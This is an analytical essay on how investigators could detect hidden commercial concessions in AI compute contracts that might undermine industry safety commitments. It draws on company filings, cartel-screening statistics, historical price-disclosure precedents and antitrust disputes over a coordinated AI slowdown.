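Anyone who suspects a hidden concession might start with a public scorecard of how well companies have kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a detailed one for the eight commitments that the Biden administration brokered in 2023. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and scores 16 companies on each. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which joined a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent.

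The companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also prints 22.9 per cent for this commitment, but that can't be right. With 11 zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21 per cent.)

These scores measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A zero means they found too little public evidence, so a company with excellent but unpublished security would also score zero. They acknowledge that publishing every detail of how a company guards its weights could make the weights less secure.

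This method cannot detect a secret term. If a developer published a strict policy on access to its weights and then privately exempted a cloud partner, it would keep its points. It might keep them even if the contradiction were public. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

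A scorecard is still useful as an index of what companies have claimed. Wang and colleagues released their reasons and sources for all 480 scores, so an investigator who later obtains a contract can compare it with the company's public position. Finding the contract terms takes other methods. The six below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and each can make an ordinary deal look suspicious.

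### Comparing both sides' filings

The two parties to a contract rarely have the same duty to disclose it. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. It didn't publish the terms. Two weeks later SpaceX filed the prospectus for its own share offering, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported on. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage that names Anthropic as the customer and gives the monthly fee, the end date and the notice period. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the fee to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic's own prospectus became public more than five months later.

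SpaceX could hardly have avoided disclosing the contract, which would bring in $3.75 billion a quarter. Its AI segment had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to News Ghana's *Google Rents AI Compute From SpaceX for US$920 Million*. An investigator should therefore start with the party for which the contract is larger relative to its business, because that party is more likely to have to disclose it.

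Later documents contain different figures. The September row below comes from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw, according to CNA. The October row comes from the public version, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The exit terms in that row come from Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

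| Date in 2026 | Document | Total | Monthly fee | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX's prospectus | Nearly $45bn | $1.25bn, less in May and June | Either party, on 90 days' notice |
| 29 September | Anthropic's draft prospectus | Up to $84.5bn | Not reported | Largely cancellable on 90 days' notice |
| 26 October | Anthropic's public prospectus | Up to $120.5bn | About $3.1bn at full capacity, expected in December | Either party, on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

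Changes to the deal can explain the $75 billion gap between the May and October figures without either company having concealed anything. Infobae reports that the companies signed and amended the agreements between those months. The initial periods are harder to explain without seeing the amendments. They may have been new, or SpaceX may have left them out of its May summary. The difference could matter to a pacing agreement, because Anthropic can't cancel during those periods even if a slowdown reduces its need for compute.

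A concession could have remained hidden despite this disclosure. SpaceX revealed that Anthropic would pay less in May and June but, as IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* points out, not how much less. A lower fee is normal while a supplier is still bringing machines into service. But if the reduction had been much larger than the missing capacity justified, or had depended on Anthropic starting a training run by the end of June, the disclosure would not have shown it. There is no evidence of either.

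Companies may also leave out a customer's name. According to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026), SpaceX attributed 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue to "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter. Nvidia has done the same for years. Quartz's *3 Nvidia customers have each spent $10 billion on chips this year* describes a quarter in which Customers A, B and C each accounted for 12 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. An investigator can test a guess about such a customer's identity by multiplying the customer's share by the supplier's total revenue and comparing the result with the payments due under known contracts.

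Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, tried to reconstruct Anthropic's prospectus in June, while it was still confidential. From company announcements, press reports and SpaceX's filing, he pieced together the SpaceX contract, a commitment to Amazon of more than $100 billion and a chip lease of about $36 billion. He could not determine how much of Anthropic's revenue came from its largest customers, or how the company would account for the leases. Suppliers' disclosures are more useful for finding out what a developer buys than what it gives its customers.

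It also helps to compare successive drafts of a filing. A company that files confidentially must publish its drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX deleted an earlier draft's figure of $2.7 million per megawatt for the cost of building part of Colossus II. A supplier's costs help to show whether it is selling at a loss to favour a customer, so it is worth asking why SpaceX deleted the figure, though companies cut material from drafts for many reasons. The figure also probably excludes the chips. At $2.7 million per megawatt, a 300-megawatt site like Colossus 1 would cost $810 million, or less than $4,000 for each of its 220,000 chips, and such chips sell for far more than that.

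This method fails if neither party has to file anything, or if the important term is in a side letter that both consider immaterial. Financial filings also contain much more about money than about safety. Anthropic's draft prospectus didn't include how much the company spends on safety research, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express.

### Searching procurement and court records

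When a government is the customer, its purchasing records may show the date and value of a contract and any later changes. An investigator can compare those dates with the dates of the developer's safety decisions. Suppose an agency doubled the value of a contract a week after the developer loosened its usage policy. The agency might have been paying for a waiver, or it might have been spending the rest of its annual budget, as US agencies often do in September. The records may leave out the usage policy, and for classified work there may be no public record.

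Lawsuits can bring out documents that no company would publish, and witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution. Much of what is known about how OpenAI's safety board worked comes from such testimony. Court papers need careful reading, though, because a complaint contains only one side's allegations and lawyers choose the emails that suit their client. Companies can also settle before the evidence comes out, or agree in advance to private arbitration. Courts are also slow. Rosie Campbell testified about the launch of Microsoft's new Bing more than three years later.

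Searches should cover subsidiaries and former names. Anthropic's compute contracts are with SpaceX.AI LLC, formerly X.AI LLC, so someone who searched only for "SpaceX" could miss a lawsuit or a permit.

### Comparing the price with similar deals

In June, SpaceX disclosed that it would also rent compute to Google. Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures $920 million monthly Google deal* and News Ghana give the terms, which allow a rare comparison of two developers that buy from the same supplier.

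| | Anthropic, on the May terms | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25bn | $920m |
| Nvidia chips | More than 220,000 at Colossus 1, plus an unstated amount of capacity at Colossus II | About 110,000 |
| Monthly fee per stated chip | About $5,700 | About $8,400 |
| End date | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Protection against late delivery | None reported | Google can leave, or take less capacity for a lower fee |

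Anthropic seems to pay 32 per cent less per chip than Google. The real difference may be larger, since the calculation leaves out whatever Anthropic gets at Colossus II. But Google's chips may be better. If each did 1.5 times as much work as one of Anthropic's, the gap would disappear, and differences of that size between generations of chips are common. Google also needed the chips quickly. It called the deal "bridge capacity" to meet demand that had exceeded its forecasts, and buyers in a hurry usually pay more. Anthropic took over an entire data centre, much of which SpaceX had no immediate use for.

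So the published terms don't establish that Anthropic got a favour, let alone one that threatens a safety commitment. To go further, an investigator would need to know the model of every chip and the delivery schedule, and then calculate an effective price.

Comparing a deal with others can miss a concession if the supplier gives everyone in the sample a similar one. It also helps little with deals that have few close equivalents, which include many of the largest compute contracts.

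### Watching for unexplained changes

Even if no document mentions a concession, it may show up in a company's behaviour as a sudden change in prices, market share, compute use or release dates. Such changes can also have ordinary causes. Revenue at SpaceX's AI division rose by nearly 830 per cent in a year, to about $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. That rise would have set off any automatic alarm, but it happened mainly because SpaceX had begun renting out its data centres on a large scale, which was already public knowledge.

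A change at one company is stronger evidence of a hidden concession if similar companies didn't experience it. Suppose a developer cuts its prices by 30 per cent. If its rivals do the same, cheaper chips or stiffer competition probably explains the cut. If no other developer's prices move, the developer may have found a more efficient way to run its models, or somebody may be subsidising it. The investigator can then check whether the models also became faster, which would fit a gain in efficiency better than a subsidy.

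Release dates need the same treatment. Suppose a developer tested its last three models for 58, 63 and 61 days but the next for only 35, and released it four days before a large block of cloud credits expired. The timing is worth asking about, but the tests may have turned up fewer problems, or a competitor may have been about to release something better. Commercial pressure alone can explain a quick release. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic told investors it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive.

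Outsiders know least about how developers use their compute. In September, Anthropic reported that 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute went to safety during one sample week in July. If the company later reported 4 per cent, readers could not tell whether it had changed its priorities or picked a different sort of week.

An investigator should write down what would count as unusual before looking at the data, because dramatic events happen in this industry most months and one will always seem to line up with some contract. A concession also may not change behaviour at all. For example, a supplier's secret promise of chips if a slowdown collapses leaves no trace while the slowdown lasts.

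### Comparing the service that customers receive

Testers can look for preferential access by sending the same requests to a model through different customers' accounts and comparing the refusals, speed, usage limits and model version. Suppose the model refuses 60 of 200 borderline security questions from an ordinary account but only 20 of them from a favoured customer's account. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap. With only 20 questions, the same refusal rates would give 6 refusals and 2, a difference that could easily be luck. On Anthropic's Fable 5, testers could also check whether a favoured customer's sensitive requests go to a weaker model, as the company has announced ordinary users' requests do.

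A real difference in the model's responses can have an innocent explanation. The customer may belong to an announced programme for vetted defenders, or its own instructions may change how the model responds. A cloud company that resells the model may have added a filter. Developers also test new versions on a random share of users, so two ordinary customers can get different answers on the same day. Testers can rule out some of these explanations by using several ordinary accounts and repeating the comparison a week later.

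The main difficulty is getting access to the favoured customer's account. The customer has little reason to help and may have signed a promise not to. Some concessions also don't change the model's answers. A customer exempt from monitoring gets the same replies as everybody else, and only the developer's records would show that nobody was checking its requests. Sending dangerous requests may break the terms of service, so this work suits an evaluator with the developer's permission better than a journalist.

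### Evidence from employees and counterparties

The people who negotiated a deal can explain why a term is in it, and their testimony may be the only evidence of an unwritten promise. There may be more such people than one would expect. In 2004, Swiss officials surveyed public agencies and the firms that bid for their contracts about bid rigging, in which competitors secretly agree on who will win. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020) report in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* that everyone who answered knew bid rigging went on, and half had direct experience of it. They suspect that the true share was higher, because guilty firms had a reason to lie.

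Many people who know about a concession do not report it because they are bound by confidentiality agreements or afraid of losing their jobs. Detection therefore depends heavily on how well the monitoring system protects those who speak up. A supplier that lost the contract may be more willing to talk, but it also has a motive to exaggerate.

Unnamed sources vary in quality. Bloomberg's source, who had knowledge of the matter, identified Customer B as Anthropic, which is plausible because Anthropic had the largest known contract with the division that Customer B was paying. By contrast, according to a post on X from 11 November that purported to summarise a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, the SpaceX contract would not last beyond mid-2027. Infobae reports that neither company confirmed this. Anthropic had filed an amended prospectus with the same terms the day before the post. Those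 terms permit an exit around mid-2027, so the rumour could be true, but the post adds little to what the prospectus showed.

Honest sources can be mistaken as well. An employee may have seen a proposal that nobody signed, or may know about a discount without knowing that every large customer gets it. It helps to ask for details that another record could confirm, such as the wording of a clause, the date or the number of chips. For example, if a discount ended on 30 June, as a source claims, the supplier's revenue should be higher from July unless the customer bought less.

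Switzerland's competition commission has opened cases based on information from whistleblowers, public agencies and firms' compliance programmes. It developed statistical screens to rely less on these sources.

### What cartel screens have achieved

A cartel screen is a statistic that tends to look different when competitors collude. Suppose four firms bid for a road contract. In honest competition they might ask for 100, 104, 111 and 119. If they rigged the contract, the chosen winner might ask for 100 and the others for 108, 109 and 110, which are high enough to lose but still plausible. The rigged bids are closer together, with a standard deviation of 4.3 per cent of their average, compared with 7.7 per cent for the honest bids. The gap between the two lowest bids is also 8 times the standard deviation of the losing bids when the contract is rigged, but only about half that standard deviation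 when the bidding is honest.

In 2013 the Swiss commission opened a case against road builders in the See-Gaster region, essentially on statistical evidence from screens like these. Investigators still had to prove the case before the commission sanctioned the builders in 2016.

Rigged tenders are harder to recognise when honest bidders also take part, because their bids obscure the pattern in the cartel's bids. Wallimann and colleagues therefore calculated the statistics for every possible group of three or four bids within a tender. If at least three bidders belong to the cartel, at least one of these groups contains only cartel members. The researchers then used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to classify each tender as rigged or competitive.

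On real Swiss data, machine learning classified 81 to 83 per cent of tenders correctly when every bidder in the rigged tenders belonged to the cartel. When the rigged tenders also included honest bidders, accuracy was 61 to 77 per cent with an older set of screens and 67 to 84 per cent with the new method. A simpler method with fixed thresholds recognised only 8 to 14 per cent of these rigged tenders.

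All the methods did worse as the share of honest bids rose. The new method did not lose accuracy in a simulation where the cartel's bids stayed the same, so Wallimann and colleagues infer that real cartel members sometimes bid more competitively when outsiders take part. A cloud provider that knew investigators were looking for unusual discounts could also adapt, for instance by splitting one large discount into several small ones.

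Some later results look much better. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) reports accuracy of 94 to 99 per cent in five markets. In Finland, the method flagged 82 per cent of the tenders from the years when a cartel was active, but some of the tenders it did not flag may have been competitive and wrongly labelled as collusive. The study also found that the signs of collusion vary widely between markets, and it recommends using several kinds of screen.

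None of these figures carries over to AI contracts. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021), which covers cases in Italy, Switzerland and Japan, describes the usual procedure. Researchers take data in which they already know which auctions were rigged, divide it at random, train the method on one part and test it on the other, so both parts come from the same known cases. No comparable collection exists for compute contracts with proven hidden concessions. Compute contracts are also few and mostly private, and many have no losing bids to analyse.

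A high accuracy figure is also a poor guide to false alarms. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of railway-infrastructure procurement, distinguishes the correct-classification rate (the share of all tenders that a screen classifies correctly), recall (the share of actual cartels it catches) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). An investigator deciding whether to act on a flag needs the precision, which depends heavily on how common concessions are.

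### How much a flag is worth

Suppose an investigator screens 1,000 contracts, 50 of which contain a hidden concession. The screen catches 70 per cent of the concessions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other contracts. The figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden concession | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Clean | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

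Only 35 of the 130 flagged contracts, or 27 per cent, contain a concession. Most flags are false because clean contracts outnumber those with concessions by 19 to 1. The screen classifies 890 of the 1,000 contracts correctly, or 89 per cent. A screen that never flagged anything would classify 95 per cent correctly but would find no concessions.

If a second screen had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would flag on average 70 per cent of the 35 bad contracts already flagged and 10 per cent of the 95 clean ones, or 24.5 and 9.5. A contract flagged by both screens would therefore have a 72 per cent chance (24.5 out of 34) of containing a real concession.

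Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds of a concession start at 1 to 19. Each independent flag multiplies them by 7, because a flag is seven times as likely on a contract with a concession as on one without. The odds are 7 to 19 after one flag and 49 to 19 after two.

The starting figure matters as much as the screen, and nobody knows what it is for AI contracts. An investigator should show the result for several values:

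| Share of contracts with a concession | Chance after one flag | Chance after two independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 33% |
| 5% | 27% | 72% |
| 20% | 64% | 92% |

If the probability of a hidden concession is 27 per cent, it is reasonable to ask the company for a document, but accusing it in public would be reckless. Even at 72 per cent, more than a quarter of such accusations would be false.

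Flags from the same data are usually not independent, because one harmless fact can set off several. Suppose one screen flags contracts with a low price per chip and another flags those with a low price per megawatt. If a contract is cheap because the chips are old, both may flag it. Suppose also that the second screen flags 80 per cent of the contracts with concessions that the first has flagged, and 60 per cent of the clean ones. That leaves 28 contracts with concessions and 57 clean ones, so two flags put the chance of a concession at only 33 per cent. If the two screens always agreed, the chance would stay at 27 per cent, the same as after one flag.

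News reports can overlap in the same way. Business Today, IBTimes UK and Infobae all linked Customer B to Anthropic, but they relied on Bloomberg's single source, so they count as one piece of evidence. A low price in a supplier's filing and an employee's account of a secret deadline are much closer to independent, unless the employee got the idea from reading about the filing.

Investigators also have to count the screens that found nothing. If an investigator runs ten independent screens that each wrongly flag 10 per cent of clean deals, a clean deal has a 65 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. In the example with two screens, a contract flagged by one screen and cleared by the other has an 11 per cent chance of containing a concession, but someone who heard only about the flag would put the chance at 27 per cent.

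## Deciding what to disclose, to whom and when

An investigator who suspects that a contract may contain a hidden concession can ask to see it, but the company can usually refuse. A disclosure rule would give someone the right to see the terms before any suspicion arose. Choosing who should have that right is difficult because the details that expose a concession, such as a price or a deadline, are also valuable to competitors and sometimes to attackers.

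### Four possible recipients

| Arrangement | Detection | Trade secrets | Security | Risk of price collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Strong for the terms covered, since anyone can check them | Lost | Poor for access terms, which show attackers whose accounts to steal | High |
| Confidential filing with a regulator | Strong if the regulator can demand documents and punish false ones | Safe from rivals unless someone leaks | As good as the agency's own security | Low |
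| Reporting to an independent trustee | Good for contracts that signatories file, weak for those they hold back | Safe from rivals unless someone leaks | One store of secrets for thieves to aim at | Low if the trustee reports only on compliance |
| Exchange among signatories | Strong, since rivals understand the terms and have every reason to look | Lost to the companies that matter most | More copies, so more places to steal from | Highest |

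Public disclosure reaches everyone who relies on a commitment, including employees who could point out that a filing is false. But companies resist publishing prices, as the redactions in Anthropic's prospectus show. A rule with a wide exception for confidential terms would let them withhold the terms that matter.

A regulator can compel disclosure despite a refusal. In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Those subpoenas followed widely known incidents, but a hidden concession may cause no incident until the commitment fails, so a regulator would need a standing right to see the contracts. The government is also a customer. A developer that had secretly waived a safeguard for one department would be reporting the waiver to another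 part of the same administration, and the developer's rivals might never hear of it.

An independent trustee is a neutral body that receives confidential terms from all signatories and reports only on compliance. It can compare different signatories' contracts, which would be hard for any one company to do lawfully. Unlike a regulator, it has only the powers that the signatories give it by contract.

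Direct exchange is the quickest arrangement and needs no new institution. But each developer learns how much compute its rivals will have, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues such knowledge can lead teams to cut back on safety. Companies that show each other their prices can also keep them high more easily, which has happened under rules very like those a safety agreement might adopt.

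### How sugar refiners abolished secret concessions

In December 1927, after years of falling margins, fourteen companies with nearly all the cane-sugar refining capacity in the United States formed a trade association called the Sugar Institute. Louis Placé, an executive at one of the companies, wrote more than 500 pages of candid notes on the Institute's meetings. In *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin (2001) used these notes to work out how the Institute operated.

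The Institute never set a price or divided up the market. Its first rule required "open prices and publicly announced terms", so that every customer paid the same. The refiners already announced their prices and matched each other's cuts within minutes, which meant that only a secret discount could win a customer. The other rules closed off the ways of disguising one:

- A refiner could ship good sugar and invoice it as water-damaged, so members had to report the amount, location, reason and price of every damaged sale.
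- A refiner could give a favoured buyer longer to pay and still allow the 2 per cent discount for cash, so the Institute fixed the period.
- A broker who also ran a warehouse could undercharge for storage and get the money back from the refiner, so the Institute forbade brokers to store sugar.
- A late delivery saved the buyer storage costs and was worth more if the price had risen meanwhile, so members had to enforce delivery dates.

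The Institute also banned quantity discounts and long-term contracts. It paid for private investigations and audits to enforce the rule on brokers.

A safety agreement meant to abolish hidden concessions could copy most of this list. These measures worked for the refiners, whose margin rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds over its level in the preceding three years. The share of the price left over after variable costs more than doubled. Customers paid for these gains, and some also lost the delivery method they preferred. Large buyers in Buffalo wanted delivery by barge and offered to pay the higher rail rate, but the Institute refused because barge freight could hide a discount. Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, moved entirely to foreign suppliers.

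Placé's notes also show how open terms helped the members trust each other. Refiners announced unusual actions in advance so that nobody would mistake them for an attempt to steal customers, and the weekly meetings settled who was at fault when something went wrong. The members let occasional cheating pass and generally answered open violations in kind. Genesove and Mullin found harsh punishment only after massive cheating. In terms of the basic test, advance notice lowered the false alarm rate, which would also benefit a safety agreement.

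The refiners had shown their code of ethics to the Department of Justice before adopting it. The department later prosecuted them, and in 1936 the Supreme Court ruled against most of the Institute's practices. The Court accepted that a refiner could announce its prices in advance, but it condemned the joint steps to make sure that nobody departed from those prices. It also objected that the Institute collected statistics for its members and withheld some of them from customers.

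### When a regulator published the prices

The Danish competition authority produced a similar result while trying to do the opposite. Suppliers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave most buyers large confidential discounts. In October 1993 the authority decided to publish the prices buyers were actually paying, hoping that they would shop around.

The Danish competition authority collected invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 production sites in three regions. For each site it published the list price, the average price and the average of the five lowest prices, usually quarterly, with a three-month delay. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that average prices for the two grades rose by 19 per cent between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9 per cent. Different suppliers' prices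 also converged around Aarhus. The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996.

The study considers three other explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand recovered | Concrete production rose by almost 20 per cent in 1994 | Production was still below its 1991 level |
| Suppliers ran out of capacity | Demand was rising | In 1987 they had made over 50 per cent more concrete using about 41 per cent of production capacity and 62 per cent of delivery capacity |
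| Materials and labour cost more | None | Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper |

Albæk and colleagues conclude that publication let suppliers see each other's discounts and stop undercutting. Their conclusion is persuasive because the prices of the two published grades rose much faster than the average value of all concrete. The evidence has limits, though. The price series begins in January 1994, so nobody can compare it with the same suppliers' discounted prices in earlier years. The six sites in the Aarhus region carry about 70 per cent of the weight in the national index, and prices rose much less in the other two regions. In a supplement, the three economists argue that there was no local building boom to explain the difference. Their explanation fits the pattern, because the sampled plants supplied nearly all of the market in the city of Aarhus but only part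 of it in Copenhagen.

Publishing prices doesn't always raise them. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, a later survey by Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007), describes how better information can help buyers choose or help sellers collude. The compute market has the features that made publishing prices risky in the Danish concrete market, with few sellers, large confidential discounts and repeated dealings between the same companies. A rule that made every developer and cloud provider publish its prices might expose hidden concessions but also make AI more expensive.

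### The antitrust dispute over pacing

The main US law on agreements between competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning no benefit can excuse them. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, and that agreements whose only purpose is to limit output are illegal *per se*. Developers that jointly funded safety research and each set their own timetable would be in a much stronger legal position than developers that agreed to slow down together.

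A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978.

Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products and that subscribers are therefore getting less for their money. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They want triple damages, a jury trial and, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), an order against joint limits on development speed, computing and training capacity,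 or release dates. Such an order would still let each company slow down on its own.

The plaintiffs have no leaked documents. They rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and they treat Amodei's essay as an offer that the others accepted (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They also use the companies' caution against them, arguing that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and its policy chief then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

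The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement. The September posts contained no binding number or date, and a company may lawfully endorse a rival's opinion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July, when employees of the leading companies signed a statement about competitive pressure. In that statement, however, the employees asked the government to act. A record of signatories exchanging release dates or compute prices would give the plaintiffs much of the evidence they lack. Anyone designing a disclosure rule therefore has to assume that a hostile lawyer will eventually read everything the signatories sent each other.

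The case was still at an early stage when last reported. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, Levine (2026) wrote on 3 October that the court had not certified a class. Certification would let the four plaintiffs sue on behalf of other subscribers. Levine's site lists class actions for consumers, so the court's own docket, number 3:26-cv-10693, is a better source for the status of the case.

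Meanwhile the developers have asked for protection. They approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That is a good deal more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Current and former officials have mostly been sceptical, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their replies:

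- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the large developers would use both to keep smaller ones out.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern.
- Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, said that AI has no exemption from laws already on the books.
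- Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

Hanley and Rao (2026) call the developers' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Before the dispute began, however, Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial.

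Guidance from the agencies looks more likely than an exemption. The Justice Department is reportedly considering guidance, and on 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on the subject. Most opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance or a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a company's plan. One contributor warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

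Guidance would give signatories limited assurance. It describes what the agencies intend to do, and courts may find it persuasive, but it can't stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing. The sugar refiners had consulted the Justice Department, which later sued them.

### Separating safety facts from commercial plans

The closest precedent is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity from the Justice Department and the FTC. It says companies can normally share technical information about threats, such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it, without raising antitrust concerns. It doesn't give the same assurance about prices, output or strategic plans. Mondaq considers the statement a useful guide for sharing a model's vulnerabilities or reports of misuse, but thinks that sharing information about model capabilities, release timing and investment in training is legally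 riskier.

Applied to joint safety commitments, the distinction suggests this division:

| Information | Suitable recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A method of defeating a model's safeguards | Other signatories at once, the public after a repair | Rivals may have the same weakness |
| A report of an accident or misuse | Other signatories and the public, without details that help attackers | It says little about price |
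| The number of safeguard exemptions and the grounds for them | Other signatories and the public | Names and prices aren't needed |
| Discounts, loan rates and revenue targets | The trustee | Rivals could use them to avoid competing |
| Release dates and planned training runs | The trustee | They reveal future output |
| Whether any contract rewards a breach | Other signatories, as a yes or no | The terms stay private |

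The last row covers the central problem, which is that other signatories need to know whether a discount expires before a slowdown ends, but not how large the discount is or exactly when it expires. A trustee can read the terms and answer only yes or no. Even that answer can reveal something about the terms if it concerns a single contract that everyone knows about, so the trustee should report on all of a signatory's contracts together and on fixed dates.

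An average of a few developers' prices can still reveal information about rivals. If three developers learn that they pay an average of $2.40 per chip-hour, one that pays $3 can work out that the other two pay an average of $2.10. For years the US agencies treated surveys of health care prices as normally acceptable if an outside party ran them, the data were over three months old, and at least five providers contributed, none with more than a quarter of the total. They withdrew that guidance in 2023. Delay alone is weak protection, since the Danish concrete prices were typically three months old when they appeared.

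### Two rules about preferential terms

Investment funds have a similar problem with side letters. A hedge fund may use one to let a large investor pay a lower fee or withdraw its money early, and the other investors may never find out. In August 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that barred funds, with some exceptions, from giving one investor special rights to withdraw money or receive information if this was likely to hurt the others materially. Funds could still grant other preferences if they disclosed them. They had to describe important economic terms, such as fees, to new investors before they invested, and report the remaining preferences afterwards and once a year. The descriptions had to be specific, so a fund couldn't just say that some investors paid less, but it could leave out the favoured investor's name.

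A federal appeals court annulled the rule in June 2024, before funds had to comply with this part of it. The three judges agreed that the commission had exceeded its powers. One of the laws it relied on was meant to protect retail customers. The other allowed rules against fraud, but the commission had not shown a close enough link between fraud and the practices it was regulating. The court did not decide whether disclosing side letters is a good idea, and because the rule never operated, there is no evidence of how well it would have worked. A regulator that wanted similar filings from AI developers would need a law that clearly covers them. Signatories could avoid that problem by agreeing in a contract to disclose their side letters.

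The rule's two-part structure would suit a safety commitment. Signatories could forbid any benefit that grows if the recipient breaks its promise, and allow other special terms if they are disclosed. But the rule requires disclosure to all investors, and requiring disclosure to all signatories would work less well. Investors in a fund don't normally compete to sell the same product, so telling all of them about a discount carries less risk of collusion than telling OpenAI what Google pays.

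Governments have dealt with the same temptation in export finance. Each can help its own manufacturers by lending cheaply to foreign buyers, but if all do it, taxpayers lose and no country gains an advantage. Since 1978 a group of wealthy countries has limited this through an arrangement hosted by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The arrangement sets minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods. A government that wants to offer certain special terms must notify the others, normally at least ten calendar days before it commits itself. For some terms, another government can ask for a discussion, and the first must then wait another ten days. The others may also match the offer.

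Advance notice has a large advantage over an annual report because it lets the other parties object while the deal can still change. A developer could use the same procedure for a safeguard waiver, telling the trustee ten days before it took effect. An urgent exemption, such as one for a hospital under attack, would need a shorter period.

The right to match would work less well for AI developers. In export finance, it removes the reason to offer a subsidy, because rivals will cancel out the advantage. If one developer waived a safeguard and the others could match it, all of them might end up without the safeguard. Governments can also discuss loan terms with each other, while companies that discussed their own terms could be sued. The notice procedure fails when a government hides its special terms, just as it would if a developer had a secret side letter.

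### What a most-favoured-customer clause would do

A most-favoured-customer clause is a supplier's promise to give a customer any lower price it gives another customer. Suppose a cloud provider sells 100 million chip-hours to each of four developers at $3 an hour. Secretly halving the price for one developer would cost the provider $150 million. If the other three have the clause and can enforce it, the provider would have to halve their prices too, at a total cost of $600 million, so it would probably not grant the discount.

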